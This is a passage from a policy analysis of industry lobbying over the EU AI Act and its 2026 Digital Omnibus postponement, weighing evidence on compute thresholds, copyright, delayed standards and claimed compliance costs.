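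In January 2024 the German government was still hesitating over whether to approve the text. On 26 January the German AI Association said it was following this with some astonishment, and asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage than its adoption (KI Bundesverband, 2024). With European elections and a new Commission coming, companies could spend months not knowing which rules would apply to their products. The association still wanted corrections, above all to the definition of AI, but it did not mention duties on models. When the Council adopted the Act in May, the association said in *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (KI Bundesverband, 2024) that its members now had clarity on most points, and that success would depend on applying the rules in the same way in every country.

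### How much of this was lobbying

The best evidence of influence concerns two companies, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted twelve meetings from June to November 2023 between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models, which became the government's position. In France, Mistral had O's support, and President Macron invited the company to dinner along with the AI startup Dust. Dust's co-founder Stanislas Polu wrote afterwards that he could say something one week and see the state announce something "based on that the next week". Aleph Alpha and Mistral were both content with the final Act, which Mistral's Arthur Mensch called "perfectly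 manageable for us".

This shows that the companies had access and that what the governments said closely matched what the companies asked for, but not that the governments would otherwise have acted differently. A government that wants a national AI champion already has a reason to listen to companies that could become one. Germany was already funding language model development in 2022, and Corporate Europe Observatory itself cites an economy ministry memo from April 2023, before those meetings, that recommended making the ministry more visible on AI. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an academic study of the Act, also names protection of Mistral and Aleph Alpha as the governments' motive, but attributes it to member states' calculations of what EU rules would cost their industries.

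The last French gains fit that reading. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France dropped its resistance in February 2024 after securing regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrets in the Act's preamble. Both would be useful to Mistral, and only a government could have obtained them.

The evidence that the associations had influence is weaker. The German AI Association argued against regulating models in July, months before the governments' paper, but so did many others, and the Commission's 2021 draft had started from the same idea. The association's November statement could not have shaped the paper, because it came twelve days later. The user numbers in the annex resemble the DIGITAL SME Alliance's proposal, but EU platform law already used such counts.

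### The threshold and the code of practice

In December 2023 the Alliance expected the threshold to cover "only three US-based companies". Three months later Corporate Europe Observatory thought that only GPT-4 met it. The estimates differ partly because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. Computation was also an imperfect measure of ability. *Taxonomy to Regulation* points out that Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in the month of the deal, outperformed the model behind the first ChatGPT but fell below the threshold.

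A fixed threshold covers more models as developers train with more computing power. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government had asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. France also proposed extending the Digital Markets Act to the whole AI industry, which is close to the Alliance's idea of regulating by market power.

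Cédric O was still criticising the threshold in May 2026, when he told the French inquiry that it makes no sense to regulate a model based on the computing power used to train it, whether it is used to study clouds or to recommend cat videos. He would accept strong duties for risky uses or for companies with very many users, and he and the Alliance now agree about such companies. He said the rule was no problem for a company with Mistral's money but was one for small newcomers, who spend their time on lawyers. His remark doesn't establish whether Mistral has a model above the threshold, and the claim about newcomers is doubtful, since few small firms can afford that much computation. When Cyrielle Chatelain asked which articles caused the trouble, O could not remember, according to the Assemblée nationale record. He also said that developers above the threshold must seek an authorisation,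 but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission.

The 2025 code of practice let developers show which commitments they would accept. Providers of general-purpose models can follow it voluntarily to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright and systemic risk. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha told the Commission it would sign only the chapters on transparency and copyright, because it had moved away from developing the most advanced models. Two years after objecting to duties on developers, the company was also adapting models made by others, which made it partly a downstream firm with an interest in those developers' documentation.

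These were the companies' decisions and don't show what their associations thought of the code. Signing it also doesn't prove that the code was demanding. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that large technology companies had lobbied to weaken it and had "structural advantages from early on in the process", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

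France Digitale did not raise the duties of model developers or the threshold again when it published its demands on the Digital Omnibus on AI in March 2026, perhaps because the Commission's proposal was mainly about other parts of the Act.

### Copyright

France Digitale has its own detailed position on copyright. Since 2019, EU law has let companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. In 2023 the German AI Association considered this rule sufficient for AI training. The dispute in France was about proof, because an author can rarely show what went into a model.

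A bill by the senator Laure Darcos would shift that burden to AI companies. The Senate had already passed it when Noël opposed it before the inquiry in April 2026. Noël cited the difficulty of proof and the risk of driving developers abroad, and also feared that developers would avoid French works, so that French culture would fade from the models everyone uses. Chatelain replied that, according to the news site Mediapart, Mistral had copied entire books, and asked what use a French model was if it broke French rules as the American ones did. Noël answered with the milder case of a museum visitor's photograph that happens to show a painting. Such photographs are a real difficulty for anyone collecting web pages automatically, but they do not excuse copying a whole book.

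According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, the levy Noël suggested comes from a France Digitale proposal of December 2024 and would finance a fund for rights holders. Developers would not have to trace each work, and the fund would pay authors who cannot prove that a model used theirs. But authors would lose much of their power to refuse the use of their work unless the opt-out were kept.

France Digitale wants to change the opt-out, which Noël had mentioned in April as a way for authors to keep their work out of training. Two months later, in its reply to the EU's review of copyright law, France Digitale (2026) asked the Commission to keep the text and data mining exception and complained that the opt-out can "significantly restrict European startups' access to data".

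## The push to postpone the Act, and the evidence on its costs

Once the AI Act was in force, the associations mainly asked for more time. The high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act states these duties in general terms, so it requires a hiring tool to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify which tests the provider should run or how many errors are allowed. Technical standards are meant to supply those details, and authorities must presume that a firm following an official standard meets the duties that standard covers. A firm may comply in another way, but it then has to show for itself that it meets the duties, which is hard without a legal department.

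The standards were late. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, Sebastiano Toffaletti (2025) counted 15 published out of 45 needed and expected nearly half to be missing in August 2026. Toffaletti is secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, but the gap he described was real, and other help for small firms was also late. In May 2025 only Spain had a regulatory sandbox ready, and ten member states had not proposed a law to create one. Only eight of the 27 had clearly designated the authorities that would supervise the market.

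### Two letters in the summer of 2025

Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted the first letter in June 2025, after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reports that close to 30 founders, executives and investors backed it, including Anton Osika of the coding company Lovable and the podcaster and investor Harry Stebbings. The letter, published on 30 June, warned against "a rushed ticking time bomb". Julia Elf, co-founder of Schildt's new company, said startups might move abroad and investors might start avoiding European companies.

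Some supporters of a pause did not want a weaker law. Oscar Höglund of the music company Epidemic Sound feared that the unfinished code of practice for general-purpose models would weaken copyright duties, and he wanted time to strengthen them. John Diklev of the energy company Flower thought the Act did too little for clean power. TomTom's head of public affairs complained about missing standards and unclear rules for firms that build on other companies' models. All three spoke to Sifted for *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025).

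On 3 July a second group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The American venture-capital firm General Catalyst led the initiative, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who had helped organise the executives' letter of June 2023, headed it. Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* gives the number of signatories as 49, and the list on the initiative's website has since grown to 58. They include the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies, as well as those of many younger companies. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who had signed the 2023 letter, also signed this one.

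Four startup or AI associations were also on the list: the German AI Association, the German Startups Association, the Dutch Startup Association and the European AI Forum. Robert Kilian signed for the German AI Association and Daniel Abbou for the Forum. France Digitale and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance were not on the list.

The signatories wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The duties on models were due within a month, and the code of practice that would explain them had not yet appeared. The missing code justified a delay of a few months better than one of two years. Mistral signed the code once it was published. The companies did not necessarily object to most of the Act. Hugo Weber of the software company Mirakl, whose co-founder had signed the call for a pause, said the firm was "comfortable with 90%" of the Act, according to Sifted's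 *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). He mainly wanted to know when modifying someone else's system turns a deployer into a provider.

The Commission refused, citing the legally binding deadlines (ActuIA, *Stop the Clock*). In September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the European Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table" (Kroet, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). Two months later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. This did not strictly contradict Volman, who had ruled out only a general pause, but it gave the executives much of what they had asked for.

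On 9 July 2025, civil-society groups sent the Commission a letter against delaying or reopening the Act. Stieffatre, in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, counted 43 associations, while EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, counted 52 experts, academics and organisations in its own announcement. The signatories saw no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary and thought even small changes would undermine legal certainty.

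Some campaigners also blamed companies for the late timetable. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation, called it "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical" to cause delays and then cite them as a reason to reopen the law. Industry takes part in writing the standards, but Bering doesn't name a company that held them up in his published remark.

### Fixed dates or a condition

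The associations agreed that the Act should be delayed but wanted different kinds of delay. In October 2025 the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) asked for at least 12 to 24 more months for high-risk duties. The Forum argued that a firm needs at least a year to put a standard into practice once it exists.

In an undated joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for a delay until at least August 2027, and longer if necessary, until six months after all the standards, sandboxes and guidance were working. In his article, Toffaletti asked for the six-month condition to apply only to small firms. Under that proposal, large companies would have had to comply in August 2026 with half the standards missing.

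The Commission's proposal also tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards or guidance, but its condition was weaker because it set final dates. The duties would start no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, even if neither standards nor guidance were ready.

France Digitale opposed it in March 2026 and asked for the two final dates to be fixed, with guidance ideally six months earlier. A startup can plan its budget and product launches around a fixed date. But if the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them. DIGITAL SME's condition would have protected firms against that, but it would also have let a slow standards committee postpone the law indefinitely.

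The European AI Forum sought changes to the duties on general-purpose models, which neither France Digitale nor DIGITAL SME did in these papers. It wanted a rule that releasing a model under an open licence is not "placing on the market". This would free non-commercial developers from all of a provider's duties, whereas the Act lifts only some. The Forum itself complained that nobody knows where non-commercial activity ends, so its exemption might have covered a very large model that a company releases free of charge to attract customers.

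The European DIGITAL SME Alliance was more concerned about Europe's dependence on foreign technology than about the delay. Its *Digital Omnibus*, published on the day of the Commission's proposal, welcomed the delay as one of several "small but meaningful steps" but argued that simplification would not end that dependence. According to the Alliance, Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services. It asked for a preference for European suppliers in public procurement and for digital infrastructure under European control. A postponement advances neither aim, because an American company selling a hiring tool in Europe gets the same extra time as a European one.

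### What the Omnibus changed

According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026), the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun. In May, the negotiators had dropped the Commission's condition and kept only the two dates.

| | High-risk duties | Condition | General-purpose models |
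|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' letter, July 2025 | Two-year pause | None | Two-year pause |
| European AI Forum, October 2025 | 12 to 24 more months | None | Exempt non-commercial open-source developers |
| DIGITAL SME, joint letter | August 2027 at the earliest | Six months after standards, sandboxes and guidance are ready | No request |
| France Digitale, March 2026 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | None | No request |
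| Final law, July 2026 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | None | Core duties unchanged |

France Digitale got exactly the dates it asked for, but this is weak evidence of its influence. Both dates were already in the Commission's proposal, and the French government had argued for fixed dates in the Council, according to *L'omnibus numérique européen*, a report for the French Senate (Morin-Desailly and Daniel, 2026). The European AI Forum got 16 more months for listed uses and 12 for products, for which the duties had been due in August 2027. DIGITAL SME got a longer delay than the minimum it had asked for, but not the guarantee it wanted. The executives got part of the pause they wanted for high-risk systems and none for models, since the Omnibus leaves the core duties of model providers unchanged (Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*).

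The law also widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). France Digitale had asked for the wider legal basis and had welcomed a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or material depicting child abuse. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

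Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) called on the Parliament and the member states to reject the deal because it "emboldens industry lobbying". Morin-Desailly and Daniel accepted the delay as necessary because firms had no tools for complying, but they also saw it as a form of regulatory capture and criticised the Commission for proposing the Omnibus without an impact assessment. The EU therefore changed the timetable without a new official estimate of what the Act costs, and most of the figures in circulation came from other sources.

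### Where the 58% comes from

In December 2023, just before the final talks on the Act, DIGITAL SME wrote, citing "researchers", that up to 58% of AI systems could be high-risk under the original definition and that many innovative small firms would be forced out of the market. The 58% figure is one of the best known in the debate.

The figure matches a study from March 2023, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. Its staff sorted 106 examples of AI systems from a public library, using a method they had developed with partner companies. They rated 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The remaining 42 (40%) were unclear. Counting all the unclear systems as high-risk would raise the high-risk share to 58%.

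The study gives a range of 18% to 58%. It also reports that, in discussions with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases looked likely to be low-risk. Even if half of the unclear cases had been high-risk, the total would have been 38%. DIGITAL SME's "up to" was accurate, but it left out the 18% figure and the reason to expect a result closer to it.

The sample can't show what share of European AI products is high-risk either. It contains roughly ten examples from each of ten business functions, such as marketing and purchasing. Human resources supplied ten of the 106 systems but nine of the 19 high-risk ones, so a sample with fewer hiring tools would have produced a much lower high-risk share.

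The law has also changed since appliedAI made its 2023 classifications, which were based on drafts. The final Act lets some systems in listed areas stay out of the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow preparatory task. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the 2023 classifications do not account for this exception.

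*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger 2026 study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applied the final text of the Act to 2,451 uses of AI taken from the public descriptions of 628 German AI startups. A language model classified the uses, and legal experts reviewed the results. Of the 559 startups that could be classified, 142, or 25.4%, had at least one high-risk use. Counting the other 69 as high-risk too, as the 58% figure did with unclear systems, would raise the share to 34%.

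The Institute concludes that the Commission was wrong in 2021 to expect only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. But the Commission's estimate was a share of applications, and the Institute classified each company by its riskiest use. A startup with one hiring tool and nine harmless products counts as high-risk in the study, so the study's share will be higher even if the Commission was right. The Bavarian digital ministry paid for the work through a programme that helps firms comply with the Act, and the Institute recommended the delay that the Omnibus proposed. Still, 25% is a more useful figure than 58% for German startups, and high enough to matter to the associations' members.

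### What firms expect to pay

Consultants to the Commission estimated in 2021 that a firm of 50 people would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one high-risk product, an estimate the Institute still cites. The European AI Forum wrote in October 2025 that preparation alone could cost "tens of thousands of euros", but gave no source. The two figures may cover different work, and both date from before any firm had to comply with the high-risk duties.

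In 2022 appliedAI surveyed 113 AI startups and 15 venture-capital firms across Europe. Many rated the draft Act's duties on data and risk management "difficult" to "very difficult", according to appliedAI's 2023 study. The ratings show which duties worried founders, but a difficult duty may still be affordable, and the founders were judging a draft without the standards that would explain it.

Evidence that companies leave because of the Act is weaker. Mensch wrote in April 2026 that nearly a third of Europe's unicorns (startups worth over a billion dollars) had moved their headquarters abroad, many to the United States. The French senators repeat this figure, but it doesn't separate the effect of the AI Act from that of American capital or the size of the American market. The Institute's 2026 study found no difference in private funding between high-risk and other startups. The Institute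 warns that this comparison is only descriptive. Investors may be ignoring the Act or may have expected the delay.

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) gives the fullest account of what companies object to. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks. Kilian had signed the July letter for that association four months earlier. Costas was responsible for the empirical part, which is based on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants in September and October 2025. The researchers chose interviewees to cover different views, and these included SAP, BMW, several startups, civil-society groups and DIGITAL SME.

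Most interviewees supported the Act's aims. Companies complained most about uncertainty, paperwork and overlap with other EU and national rules. The online bank N26 saw "more or less 90% overlap" between the Act's conformity assessment and German banking rules. Doreen Soeder of Tiplu, which makes medical software, thought human oversight was the only really new element for her already heavily regulated industry.

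Fifteen interviews can't establish that overlapping laws are a bigger obstacle than the Act, though some have read the study as proof of this. The two are hard to separate, because N26 has faced duplicate paperwork only since the Act was added to the banking rules. Existing rules can also make the Act easier to comply with. If a bank already does 90% of the work the Act requires, the Act should add little, provided that the bank's supervisors accept the same documents twice. A recruitment startup that had no regulator before has more to build.

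One such startup, Empion, took part. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that the company had already tested its systems and built in safeguards. But she also thought the Act might be one of European law's most significant obstacles to innovation, because a system's risk depends so much on how customers use it. A survey that asked her only whether the Act was a burden would have missed her view that the requirements could be met.

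Expectations like these affect business decisions before any duty applies. Interviewees described customers who put off buying AI and companies that avoided high-risk products. Soeder had seen tenders that required a supplier to promise that its product meets all present and future legal requirements. Clearer guidance might remove some of these early costs without changing the law. The eventual cost of compliance depends on standards that are still incomplete and on how strictly authorities apply them, and firms can't report it until the duties begin in December 2027.

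The delay also disadvantages firms that prepared early. France Digitale told the French senators in April 2026 that its members had already begun compliance work and, apart from the postponement, had not expected new measures on AI. Zerhusen had complained in the autumn that companies that took the law seriously were spending heavily while others ignored it. The companies that ignored it now have until at least December 2027 to comply with the rules for high-risk systems.
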